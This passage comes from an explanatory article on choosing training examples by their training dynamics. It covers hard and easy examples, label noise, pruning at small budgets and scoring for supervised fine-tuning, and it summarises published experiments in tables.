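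Easy examples probably help because they agree with one another. Suppose a useful feature points to the right answer in 36 of 64 ambiguous examples and to the wrong one in 28. At the start of training, when every probability is near 0.5, each example pushes the feature's weight up or down by about 0.5, so the net push is about 4. If the feature is right in 60 of 64 easy examples, the net push is about 28. Ambiguous examples can refine a rule the model has begun to learn, but they help it much less to find the rule.

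### Hard examples and wrong labels

Selecting hard examples also selects mislabeled ones. If 5% of a dataset's labels are wrong and the hardest third of the examples contains all of them, 15% of that third is mislabeled. If the hardest tenth contains 90% of them, 45% of that tenth is mislabeled, so the error rate rises as the subset shrinks. Choosing by variability instead of low confidence does not fully prevent this, since some of the errors planted in WinoGrande also gained variability.

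Park, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Robust Data Pruning under Label Noise via Maximizing Re-labeling Accuracy*, using a version of CIFAR-10 with crowdsourced labels, about 40% of which are wrong. They scored the images after ten epochs of training, then trained new networks on the selected images with SOP+, a method that corrects suspicious labels during training.

| Images kept | Wrong labels when keeping 20% | Accuracy when keeping 20% | Accuracy when keeping 80% |
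|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 40% | 81.9% | 91.8% |
| Lowest loss | 0.8% | 78.8% | 92.3% |
| Most forgetting | 37.7% | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Largest gradients (GraNd) | 91.5% | 15.4% | 86.8% |
| Prune4ReL | 38.7% | 82.7% | 92.5% |

Nine tenths of the images selected with GraNd, a score computed early in training, were mislabelled, and a network trained on them did barely better than guessing among ten classes. Selecting the most-forgotten images did not concentrate errors, perhaps because a network that never predicts an image's wrong label in the first ten epochs cannot forget it. Training on these images still worked less well than training on random ones. Almost all of the lowest-loss images were correctly labelled, but a clean subset can be too easy, and training on them also worked less well than training on random images at this subset size.

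The value of a clean subset depends on how the network is trained. When Park and colleagues used ordinary cross-entropy training on 80% of the images, the network reached 76.4% accuracy with the lowest-loss images, compared with 67.5% with a random selection and 69.6% with the most-forgotten images. With SOP+, all three selections gave about 92%. Someone using ordinary training therefore has more reason to remove likely errors first.

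Prune4ReL, the method that Park and colleagues propose, keeps images with wrong labels if SOP+ is likely to correct them. SOP+ tends to correct an image's label when the network is confident about similar images, called its neighbours. The algorithm builds the subset one image at a time, each time adding the image that most increases the confidence of selected neighbours, summed over the whole training set. Each training image's contribution to this sum levels off as the confidence of its selected neighbours adds up, so the algorithm moves on to other neighbourhoods once one has enough support.

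A comparison on the cleaner crowd labels, of which about 18% are wrong, supports this idea. Prune4ReL and forgetting both chose subsets with 17% wrong labels, but SOP+ corrected 90% of the errors in Prune4ReL's subset and only 62% in forgetting's. Accuracy was about 88% with Prune4ReL and 82% with forgetting. A random subset reached 87.5%, so Prune4ReL beat forgetting mostly because forgetting did worse than random selection.

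### When little data is kept

Selecting hard examples can also fail on clean data. In *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained image networks from scratch on subsets of the original CIFAR-10, which has few label errors.

| Images kept | 70% of the data | 50% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.3% | 93.4% | 90.9% | 88.0% | 79.0% |
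| Most forgetting | 95.4% | 95.3% | 90.6% | 62.7% | 34.0% |
| Easiest | 91.5% | 88.5% | 85.6% | 81.0% | 80.6% |
| Spread over the range of scores | 95.2% | 95.1% | 90.8% | 81.8% | 59.4% |
| Spread, after removing the hardest | 95.4% | 95.0% | 93.0% | 90.9% | 85.7% |

Training on the most-forgotten images beat training on random ones when the subset contained at least half of the data. The advantage disappeared at 30%, and at 10% the most-forgotten images were 45 points worse. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) also argues that selecting examples by a score is generally unsuitable when keeping 30% of the data or less.

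Zheng and colleagues blame poor coverage. Typical images tend to be easy, so a small subset of hard images leaves out the kind that make up most of the test set. They used a trained network's internal features to measure the distance from each test image to the nearest selected image. When they kept 10% of the data, the average distance was 0.589 for random images and 0.631 for the most-forgotten ones. When they kept 70%, the two were almost equal. A 7% increase in distance seems small beside a 45-point loss of accuracy, so coverage may be only part of the cause. A network may also learn poorly when nearly all its training images are atypical, as RoBERTa did with ambiguous examples.

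Their remedy first removes a share of the hardest examples, to get rid of likely errors and leave more room for typical examples. It then divides the range of scores into 50 intervals of equal width and spreads the budget evenly over them, drawing examples at random within each interval. If an interval has too few examples, its unused budget goes to the others.

Suppose there are five intervals, with 700, 200, 60, 30 and 10 examples from easiest to hardest, and a budget of 130. An equal share would be 26, so the algorithm takes all 10 of the hardest examples. That leaves 120 for the other four intervals, or 30 each, so it takes all 30 from the next interval and 30 from each of the other three. A random draw would take about 91 of the 700 easiest examples, and a rule that picks the hardest examples would take none of them.

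The table shows that both parts matter. With 10% of the data, spreading the budget reached 59.4% accuracy without first removing hard examples, and 85.7% with that step. The best share of hard examples to remove was zero when Zheng and colleagues kept half of the data or more, and it grew as the subset shrank. They found this share by trying several values, each of which takes a training run. The smaller subsets didn't shorten training either, because every network trained for 40,000 batches, which is about 2,000 epochs with 5,000 images.

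Pretraining may allow much smaller subsets. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) took an image model pretrained on a large general dataset and fine-tuned it on only the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10. It matched or beat the same model fine-tuned on all of CIFAR-10. But RoBERTa, which is also pretrained, failed when trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, so no fraction is safe for every task.

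### How much data there was to begin with

Whether to keep easy or hard examples depends on the size of the original dataset as well as the fraction kept. Sorscher and colleagues derived this for a linear classifier that learns a rule from randomly drawn points. A first model, trained briefly, ranks the points by their distance from its decision boundary, and points close to the boundary count as hard. Keeping the hard points gives the lowest error when the original dataset has many examples per parameter, but keeping the easy ones is better when it has few. Hard points help fix the boundary's exact position, which is of little use until the model has learned from easy points roughly where the boundary lies. A ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 showed the same switch.

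The ranking also has to be accurate, because errors in even a fairly good first model limit how much data one can usefully discard. If the first model's boundary is 10 degrees from the true one, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. In this setting, a model's error rate on new points is the angle divided by 180 degrees, so these first models have error rates of only 5.6% and 11%.

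Sorscher and colleagues compared selection methods on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Only a few methods could match the accuracy of training on the full dataset using about 80% of the images. Every method also made the classes more unequal in size, as filtering out errors does. The imbalance lowered accuracy, so the researchers had to rebalance the classes.

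Wrong labels can make easy examples more useful than hard ones, even when data are plentiful. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) studied a similar linear classifier whose training labels come from an imperfect labeller with a tilted boundary. They proved that, when selecting a fixed fraction of a very large dataset, it is best to choose the hardest examples if both the labels and the difficulty ranking are accurate, but the easiest if the ranking is accurate and the labels are poor.

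Suppose the labeller's boundary is tilted 18 degrees from the true one, which makes 10% of the labels wrong. The mislabelled points all lie between the two boundaries. A point 0.1 standard deviations from the true boundary has about a 38% chance of being mislabelled, but a point one standard deviation away has only a 0.1% chance. Keeping only the easy points, which are far from the boundary, therefore removes nearly all the errors.

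The second result assumes that the ranking is better than the labels. Training dynamics usually come from a model that learned from those same labels, so systematic errors in the labels may also bias the ranking. A few hundred verified labels may help more with this problem than a different score.

In *Hard Way, The Only Way*, Dohmatob (2026) derived the best selection for a linear classifier with *N* input dimensions and a dataset of *P* examples, where *P* is much larger than *N*. If the labels are correct and the examples are perfectly ranked by difficulty, it is best to keep only the 2*N* hardest, which means 80 out of 40,000 examples when there are 40 dimensions. As *P* grows, the error then falls in proportion to *N*/*P* instead of the square root of *N*/*P*.

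This result is for squared loss, which penalises predictions that go past their target, so even easy points on the correct side of the boundary distort the fit. Cross-entropy has no such penalty, and networks that use it may gain less from discarding easy examples. Dohmatob found that when there are few examples relative to the number of dimensions, keeping an intermediate share of the easiest ones works best if the ranking is very accurate, and keeping all the examples works best otherwise.

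### Tests on other kinds of data

The low-confidence corner of a data map can also be full of correct examples that the model can't learn. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found this in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. They were studying active learning, in which a program chooses which examples people should label next, usually those the current model is least sure of. Across five models and four datasets, none of the eight methods they tried consistently beat choosing examples at random.

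The data map suggested a reason. The active learning methods used much of their early budget on hard examples, those with low confidence and low variability. These made up 25% to 30% of VQA-2, a standard dataset with about 400,000 training questions. Karamcheti and colleagues read 100 of them from VQA-2 and 100 from GQA, a dataset of computer-generated questions. Label errors were rare. The hard VQA-2 questions required reading text in the image or using outside knowledge. The hard GQA questions had several possible answers, as in "what is on the shelf?", or required several steps of reasoning.

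To test this explanation, Karamcheti and colleagues removed examples with a low product of confidence and variability. After they removed half of the pool, active learning needed a third to a half as many labels as random selection to reach the same accuracy. Removing 25% or 10% helped less. The test doesn't isolate the effect of unlearnable examples, because the product is also low for very easy examples, whose variability is close to zero. If 25% to 30% of the pool was unlearnable, at least two fifths of the removed examples were learnable. The method also needs labels for the whole pool, so it can be used to diagnose why active learning failed but not to replace it.

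Whether these questions are worth keeping depends on the model. A model that can read text could learn from a question about the words on a sign, and deleting such questions would remove a skill users may want.

In *Diagnosing Medical Datasets with Training Dynamics*, Wenderoth (2024) repeated the cartography experiment on 182,822 medical exam questions, each with four possible answers. RoBERTa-large reached 36.1% after training on all of them, 33.4% on a random third and 33.0% on the ambiguous third. On 59 questions from a British exam for general practitioners, the model trained on the ambiguous third answered one more question correctly than the model trained on the random third. Wenderoth checked the 100 hardest training examples and found none labelled with a wrong answer, which is plausible because the questions come from official exams.

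Wenderoth's experiment is stronger evidence about the limits of the model than about data maps, which Wenderoth concludes don't suit medical questions. RoBERTa scored 31.7% without any fine-tuning, so even the full dataset taught it little that carried over to new questions. Its training accuracy meanwhile rose to 87.7%, so the map mostly recorded the order in which the model memorised the answers. Wenderoth also trained only once on each subset. A model that can answer most of the questions might produce a much more useful map.

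In the most recent test, *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (September 2026) studied data written by language models. They had several open models generate training sets for classifying sentiment and emotion, labelling parts of speech, and analysing sentence structure. They mapped these datasets and human-written ones with RoBERTa, and trained new models on a third of each dataset.

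For the generated data, training on the third with the highest correctness tended to give the best and most consistent results, especially on out-of-distribution tests. The hardest examples and those with the highest confidence generally did worse. For human-written data, even the high-confidence third worked well. Lago and colleagues don't test why, but the hardest generated examples may be faulty, and those with the highest confidence may be repetitive. The model probably predicts many examples correctly in every epoch, so they tie for the highest correctness. If so, selecting the third with the highest correctness is close to sampling at random from the examples the model learns reliably.

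The maps of generated data were also less stable across models. When Lago and colleagues replaced RoBERTa with another model, human-written sentiment examples shifted in no consistent direction, but generated ones tended to become either easier or harder, depending on the model. Scores for generated data should therefore come from a model similar to the one that will be trained on it.

### A rule for choosing

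The rule below goes from the conditions that make selection pointless to those in which it is most likely to help.

1. If the scoring model does little better on held-out data than it did before fine-tuning, its map is not a basis for selection. Wenderoth's ambiguous third was no better than a random one.
2. If the test data resemble the training data and training time is affordable, use everything except the likely errors. In the cartography experiments, no subset beat the full dataset by more than 0.2 points on the dataset's own test.
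3. If many labels are wrong, clean them before looking for hard examples. Low-confidence and ambiguous thirds worked on SNLI, where roughly 6% of examples are wrong or ambiguous by the earlier estimate. When Park and colleagues kept the 20% of images with the largest gradients from labels that were 18% wrong, two thirds of the selected labels were wrong and accuracy fell to 24%. The safe limit probably lies somewhere between, but these are different tasks and subset sizes. If cleaning is impossible, low-loss examples suit ordinary training, and a random subset or Prune4ReL suits a method that corrects labels.
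4. If the original dataset is small, keep all of it. If some of it has to go, the results of Sorscher and colleagues favour keeping the easy examples.
5. If the labels are good, the dataset is large and the aim is to do well on unfamiliar data, try the most ambiguous third to half. Swayamdipta and colleagues found their gains at a third. Before training, read a sample of the hard examples to see whether they are errors, or questions that the model has no means of answering.
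6. If the budget is below about 30% of the data, spread the selection over the range of scores and leave out the hardest examples, as Zheng and colleagues did. A purely ambiguous subset needs at least some easy examples, and a tenth was enough on WinoGrande.
7. If a language model wrote the data, start with the examples that the scoring model predicts correctly throughout training. This advice rests on one set of experiments, so it is the least certain.

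## Applying the method to supervised fine-tuning of language models

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained language model on prompts paired with target responses, such as questions with good answers. The label is now the whole response. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and SFT minimises the average cross-entropy loss over the response's tokens. Each token has its own probability, so there is no longer one obvious probability to record for each example at each checkpoint.

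A 200-token response has many valid wordings, and a model that would have phrased the answer differently gives the recorded one a low probability. Fine-tuning often lasts only one to three epochs. Much of the material also appeared in the pretraining data, so a high probability may have little to do with the fine-tuning data.

### One probability for a long response

The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.60 and a 100-token response 0.006, so ranking by this product would mostly sort responses by length. Qin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Cartographer*, use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead:

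*p* = exp[(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)].

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*ₜ is token *t* of the response and *T* is the number of response tokens. This length-normalised probability is the exponential of minus the average token loss, so it can be computed directly from the logged loss of each response. For a one-token answer, it is the ordinary probability of the label. Confidence and variability are the mean and standard deviation of this probability over checkpoints, as before.

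The score's weakness is that it dilutes errors. Suppose a response is correct except for one token, such as a digit in a date, and the model gives that token a probability of 0.001.

| Response | Tokens | Length-normalised probability |
|---|---|---|
| One token at 0.001, the rest at 0.95 | 10 | 0.48 |
| One token at 0.001, the rest at 0.95 | 100 | 0.89 |
| One token at 0.001, the rest at 0.95 | 500 | 0.94 |
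| Correct but unusually worded: 20 tokens at 0.3, the rest at 0.95 | 100 | 0.75 |

Without the error, the first three responses would all score 0.95. The wrong token adds about 6.9 to the total loss whatever the length, but a longer response averages that over more tokens, so the 100-token response drops only to 0.89. The correct but unusually worded response scores 0.75, so it would come before the 100-token response with the wrong date in a list of low-confidence responses. The tokens after the error may not lower the score much further, because the model computes each probability from the recorded text so far, including the error. After a wrong date, it may assign a high probability to a sentence that follows from that date.

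Saving the log-probability of every response token is therefore worthwhile, and takes about 300 megabytes for 50,000 responses of 300 tokens at five checkpoints. The lowest token probability easily separates the two 100-token responses (0.001 against 0.3), but it also flags correct answers that contain one unpredictable token, such as a rare surname. If only part of the response can be right or wrong, such as the final number in a worked solution, scoring just those tokens avoids most of the dilution. An easy way to test any such score is to change one number or name in some verified responses and see how the altered responses rank.

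Correctness and forgetting events are harder to use in supervised fine-tuning because a model will almost never reproduce a long response word for word. Measuring them requires a way to grade sampled answers, as in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

### Recording a short run

One checkpoint per epoch gives only three columns in a three-epoch run. Qin and colleagues train for five epochs to measure the dynamics but fine-tune their final models for three. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Steele (2026) records losses every 100 steps and at the end of each epoch, which gives 39 checkpoints in five epochs.

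Measurements from checkpoints within the first epoch can be misleading. Halfway through the epoch, the model has trained on only half of the examples, so an example may look easy just because its batch came early. Measuring at the end of each epoch avoids this problem, as does averaging over runs with different data orders.

Recording each response's probability before training is also useful. In a classifier with a new output layer, the initial probabilities are arbitrary, but a language model that generates text can already give a response a meaningful probability before the first update. If that probability starts at 0.9, fine-tuning had little to add, whereas a rise from 0.2 to 0.9 means the model learned something from the data, though possibly only the preferred format.

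### Following tokens instead of responses

An average over a response hides how differently its tokens behave. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) measured these differences during continued pretraining, which comes before SFT and uses ordinary text instead of prompts and responses. They trained the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text and recorded the losses of about 320,000 held-out tokens after every billion training tokens.

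| Loss over the run | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Stayed low | 51% |
| Fell | 26% |
| Rose | 12% |
| Stayed high | 11% |

Only about a quarter of the tokens showed the clear drop in loss expected from training. For many of the tokens whose loss stayed low or high, the loss also fluctuated throughout.

Lin and colleagues compare each token's loss with the loss of a reference model trained on a small, carefully chosen dataset, because a high loss alone doesn't show whether a token is worth training on. The *excess loss* is the current model's loss minus the reference model's. Suppose the current model has a loss of 3 on each of three tokens. A step in a derivation with a reference loss of 0.5 has an excess loss of 2.5, so it is learnable. An arbitrary name with a reference loss of 2.9 has an excess loss of 0.1, and a wrong digit with a reference loss of 6 has an excess loss of −3. Training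 on only the 60% to 70% of tokens with the highest excess loss would drop the name and the digit but keep the rest of the text.

Training TinyLlama on selected tokens instead of every token raised its average accuracy on mathematics and science tests from 21.6% to 38.1%. The reference model had learned from half a billion high-quality tokens, some written by GPT models, that the comparison model never saw, so part of the gain may come from that extra data. When Lin and colleagues tried the method without a high-quality reference set, the average gain was at most 3.3%. The advantage also shrank when they fine-tuned the selectively trained and comparison models on the same 69,000 solutions, to 6.2 points for TinyLlama and 2.7 for the larger Mistral-7B.

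Later methods apply similar ideas to fine-tuning. *ssToken* (2025) argues that token selection needs more practical and flexible methods than those that use a reference model, which must be trained on a high-quality dataset for the task. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) compares the token losses of two models and combines the differences into one score per example, because a prompt and its response usually have to be kept or dropped together.

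Dropping suspicious tokens can also do harm. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) trained small models to mark names in text, using labels from large language models. During training they ignored some words where the model disagreed with the label, selecting them with a threshold based on the model's confidence. One version used a single threshold for all disagreements, while others targeted one type of error, such as names that the labels had missed.

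| Dataset | Ordinary training (F1) | One rule for all disagreements | Best rule for one type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR (diseases and chemicals) | 69.6 | 64.4 | 70.7 |
| NoiseBench (news) | 73.7 | 73.6 | 75.7 |
| OntoNotes (18 types of name) | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.5 |

The single rule did no better than ordinary training on any of the three datasets and scored five points lower on one. Most words are not part of a name, so disagreements about the few that are can be the most informative part of the data. The best rule also differed between datasets, so someone without clean labels would have to guess it or inspect a sample to find which errors are common.

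### Hidden Cartographer: choosing what to annotate and train on

*Hidden Cartographer* is the most direct attempt to use data maps for SFT. It considers a team that has many prompts and must pay experts to write the responses. The team has one budget for annotation and a smaller one for training.

The method first rescales confidence and variability so that each runs from 0 to 1 within the current pool of examples. Calling the rescaled values *C* and *V*, it computes

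score = 0.5*C* + 0.5*V* − 0.2(|*C* − median of *C*| + |*V* − median of *V*|).

The last term penalises examples that are far from the middle of the pool. If the four invented trajectories from earlier formed a pool, the late learner would score 0.62, the fluctuating example 0.50, the easy one 0.43 and the probably mislabelled one −0.17.

Despite the penalty, the score always rises with confidence and variability. Raising *C* or *V* by 0.1 adds 0.07 to the score below the median and 0.03 above it. An example cannot have both very high confidence and high variability, so if the pool covers the whole data map, the highest possible score is at a confidence of about 0.72 and a variability of about 0.45. An example near that point might have a probability close to 0 at the first checkpoint or two and close to 1 afterwards. The method therefore favors examples that the model could not answer at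 first but learned during the run.

Qin and colleagues tested whether position on the map matters by splitting the medical data into four regions. They drew a subset the size of 15% of the pool from each region and fine-tuned a model on it. They treat the region that gave the best results on medical tests as the target for selection. They also tried five sets of weights for the score. Weights that favoured confidence selected trivially easy examples, and weights that favoured variability selected unstable ones. Equal weights did best. They compared the weights by performance on medical tests, so the method's medical results may be slightly optimistic. The law and finance experiments used the same weights.

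#### Predicting the dynamics from the prompt

The score requires a response, which the team does not have before annotation. Qin and colleagues therefore predict confidence and variability from the model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers that the network computes internally as it reads the prompt. They take it from the last layer at the last token of the prompt. The procedure for medicine and finance is:

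1. Have experts annotate a random 5% of the pool.
2. Fine-tune the model on the annotated examples for five epochs, and compute each one's confidence and variability.
3. Train a small predictor that maps hidden states to these two values.
4. Score the remaining prompts with the predictor, and have experts annotate the top-scoring 5% of the pool.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until 30% of the pool is annotated.
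6. Recompute the actual dynamics for that 30%, and keep the half with the highest scores.

For law, the annotation budget is 20% and the final training set is 10%. With 5% of the data annotated, the predictions correlated with the actual values at about 0.8 for confidence and 0.55 to 0.68 for variability, depending on the domain. In medicine, the annotated 30% contained 68% of the examples that would have scored highest if the whole pool had been annotated. A random 30% would contain about 30% of them.

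The predictor takes only the prompt as input, so it can estimate how hard a question is but not whether an expert answered it wrongly. The actual dynamics in step 6 could reveal some errors, but Qin and colleagues say their mathematical results do not show that confidence and variability identify label noise.

#### Results in medicine, law and finance

The table gives average accuracy for two models with about 7 billion parameters. All selection methods had the same budgets.

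| Domain and model | No fine-tuning | Random selection | Best other method | Hidden Cartographer | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, Llama-2-7B | 35.0% | 48.6% | 49.3% | 51.5% | 53.1% |
| Law, Llama-2-7B | 32.5% | 35.4% | 37.7% | 44.7% | 34.2% |
| Finance, Llama-2-7B | 36.8% | 74.6% | 74.0% | 77.9% | 58.6% |
| Medicine, Qwen2-7B | 53.4% | 63.0% | 63.1% | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| Law, Qwen2-7B | 39.9% | 53.5% | 57.9% | 59.3% | 54.1% |
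| Finance, Qwen2-7B | 68.9% | 76.2% | 76.7% | 78.8% | 80.0% |

Hidden Cartographer beat every other selection method in all six comparisons. Its lead over random selection ranged from 0.5 to 9.2 points and was smaller for Qwen2-7B in each domain.

The large gain in law comes almost entirely from one of three tasks, classifying cases, where Llama-2-7B scored 66.8% with the method and 41.8% with random selection. The method made no difference on detecting legal events. In finance, a random 15% of the data beat the full dataset by 16 points, so the method's win over the full dataset is weak evidence that its selection helps. The random result also suggests that something went wrong in the full training run, perhaps because most of the financial pool belongs to tasks other than those in the test.

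Several competing methods normally need responses, so Qin and colleagues had the untuned model write provisional ones for them. This greatly lowered some methods' scores. LEAD, which selects by loss, averaged 34.0% on the medical tests with provisional responses and 50.3% with real ones. Hidden Cartographer still scored higher, at 51.5%, but its advantage over competing methods would probably be much smaller on a fully annotated dataset.

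For such a team, the most useful result may be a simpler variant that annotates a random part of the pool and then chooses half of that part using its actual dynamics, with no predictor. With Llama-2-7B, this scored 51.0% in medicine, 43.3% in law and 75.5% in finance. It achieved more than four fifths of the full method's gain over random selection in medicine and law, but only about a quarter in finance.

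The method saves annotation more than computation. If every round retrains the model on all the examples annotated so far, as the published pseudocode indicates, the rounds in medicine and finance add up to about 5.25 passes over the full pool, compared with three passes for fine-tuning on the whole pool for three epochs. The last step, selecting half of the annotated examples, doesn't always improve accuracy. When Llama-2-7B trained on the entire annotated 30% instead of the selected half, it did about as well in medicine and a point better in finance, but more than three points worse in law.

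The experiments also provide little evidence about long responses. Most of the targets were exam options, yes/no/maybe answers or category names, and Qin and colleagues removed long answers from the legal data. In these tasks, a wrong answer changes a large share of the tokens, so the dilution problem hardly arises. Both models are small and old by current standards. Qwen2-7B started out much better at the tasks than the other model and gained less from selection, so the benefit could shrink further with stronger models, but Qin and colleagues did not test larger models.

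### Disputed examples under LoRA

Like many fine-tuning projects, Hidden Cartographer trains only small LoRA additions to the weights. Steele asked whether this changes the training dynamics of examples that annotators dispute. The data came from ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs from SNLI and MNLI with 100 human labels each. Steele measured disagreement by the entropy of those labels, −Σ *q* ln *q*, where *q* is the share of annotators who chose each label. Pairs below 0.4 count as undisputed, such as a pair that 87 annotators gave one label and 13 gave another. Pairs at 0.7 or above count as disputed. These pairs have at least one vote for each of the three labels, because an even split between two labels gives only 0.69.

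Steele trained six models on these pairs and 20,000 ordinary ones. With LoRA, the average loss on disputed pairs ended training higher than it started in all six models, while the loss on undisputed pairs generally fell. For Qwen2.5-3B, the largest model, the rise was about 0.1. Steele also fully fine-tuned four of the models, updating all their weights, and in those runs the loss fell on both kinds of pair.

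Steele attributes the difference to LoRA's limited capacity, which may prevent the model from fitting the common pattern and the exceptions at once. Noisy majority labels do not seem to be the cause, because training RoBERTa on the full distribution of human answers left the rise almost unchanged (0.176, compared with 0.170).

Another possible explanation is that the LoRA models may have been at an earlier stage of training. Steele used the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning, although LoRA often needs a higher one. On SNLI, RoBERTa reached 54% to 60% validation accuracy with small LoRA additions and 67% to 69% with full fine-tuning. In the worked case with 95 right labels and five wrong ones, the probability of the wrong labels also fell at first, and rose only once the model began to memorise individual images. Comparing the two methods, each at its best learning rate, would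 help settle this.

Either way, a rising loss under LoRA does not show that a label is wrong. The data map does not reliably identify disagreement either. Only 24% of the undisputed pairs fell in its easy-to-learn region, and only 33% of the disputed pairs in its hard-to-learn region. Across 25 combinations of model, dataset and training method, the rank correlation between disagreement and mean loss was always positive but never above 0.43. For RoBERTa on SNLI, the correlation was 0.31 with the smaller LoRA additions and 0.43 with full fine-tuning. All of these were classification tasks, and the two models above 200 million parameters were fine-tuned only with LoRA, so it is unknown whether the same happens with written responses or larger models.

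### Slow learning can mean new knowledge

A language model can also be slow to learn a correct response because the information in it is new to the model. Suppose a training example gives the birthplace of a little-known painter. If the painter did not appear in the model's earlier training data, the model has to memorise the town whether it is right or wrong, so the training trajectories for the two cases may look the same.

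*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) fine-tuned a model on factual questions that it had to answer from memory, and sorted the correct question–answer pairs by how reliably the model could answer them before fine-tuning. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. With early stopping, the unknown facts did little harm to its accuracy on other questions, but once the model had learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions it could previously answer. The most useful training examples overall were those that the model could answer only some of the time before fine-tuning.

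Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, followed the same process epoch by epoch. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it had already learned and 8,000 it had not, and tested it on held-out facts it had also learned before fine-tuning. In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the new facts, and accuracy on the held-out facts fell by about 15 points. Accuracy did not fall when the training set contained only facts the model had already learned.

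The cause appears to be interference between similar items. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented facts about things with realistic names or random identifiers. Facts about things with realistic names caused more forgetting as their number grew, but even a million facts about random identifiers caused almost none. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, cite related evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. They built a dataset of invented biographies to separate types of knowledge that earlier experiments had mixed together, and to test reasoning as well as recall.

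Whether to drop slow-learning facts therefore depends on the purpose of the fine-tuning. If the model only needs to learn a format or style, unknown facts bring little benefit, and removing them or stopping early protects what the model already knows. If the purpose is to teach the model about a company's products, a filter that removes low-confidence examples would discard the facts it needs to learn. The Hidden Cartographer score could instead favour new facts, because it gives higher scores to examples whose probability rises from low to high.

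Asking the original model each question several times helps tell the cases apart. If it keeps giving the same answer and the dataset gives a different one, either the model or the dataset is wrong, and a person should check. If its answers vary widely, the model probably hasn't learned the fact, and only an outside source can show whether the dataset is right, because the model's answers and training dynamics cannot.

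Kaplan and colleagues limited forgetting without dropping new facts. They first trained the model on known facts for one epoch and saved a copy. They then trained on everything, with an added penalty for moving the predicted probabilities away from the copy's. This cut the loss of accuracy on held-out facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Training only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, kept accuracy on held-out facts at 93%, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

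Both remedies also worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. Scores on known facts fell 7.4 points from their peak with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with the penalty, and 0.9 with attention-only training. A judge model preferred the responses about as often with the penalty (52.3%) as without it (50.5%), and somewhat less often with attention-only training (47.2%).

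### How much bad data matters

It helps to know which errors do damage before trying to detect them. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compared wrong targets with spelling and grammar mistakes in the inputs. The wrong target was the opposite label for sentiment, an answer from another example for question answering, and a sentence from another example for translation. The table gives accuracy for sentiment, F1 for question answering, and BLEU (overlap with a reference translation) for translation.

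| Task and model | Clean data | 20% wrong targets | 40% wrong targets | 40% of inputs with typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
| Question answering, Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
| Question answering, Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 73.9 | 83.7 |
| Translation, Qwen2-0.5B | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.7 | 44.5 |
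| Translation, Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.4 | 52.0 |

Wrong targets did far more harm than typos or grammar mistakes, which were about equally harmless. Translation suffered least, possibly because unrelated sentences share no pattern that could displace what the model already knows about translating. The individual figures are not very reliable. For example, with 30% wrong targets, Llama-2-7B scored 52.2 on question answering, much worse than with 40%, and 95.1 on sentiment, better than with clean data.

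It is also unclear whether LoRA protects against such errors. Kim and colleagues, cited in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, found LoRA and similar methods more robust to wrong labels than full fine-tuning because they have less capacity to memorise. But in that paper's own test on GPT-2, with 40% of the sentiment labels flipped, LoRA reached 73.9% and full fine-tuning 75.5%.

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, damaged the prompts more severely. They deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words in up to 100% of about 123,000 instructions, leaving the responses intact. After one epoch, Llama-3.1-8B trained entirely on damaged instructions scored 66.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.8% after training on clean ones. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, it scored 66.2%, compared with 63.0%. The MMLU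 result is weak evidence about the effect of damaged instructions, because the model had also scored 65.8% before any fine-tuning, so even clean data had not changed its score. Still, the results of both papers support checking responses before prompts.

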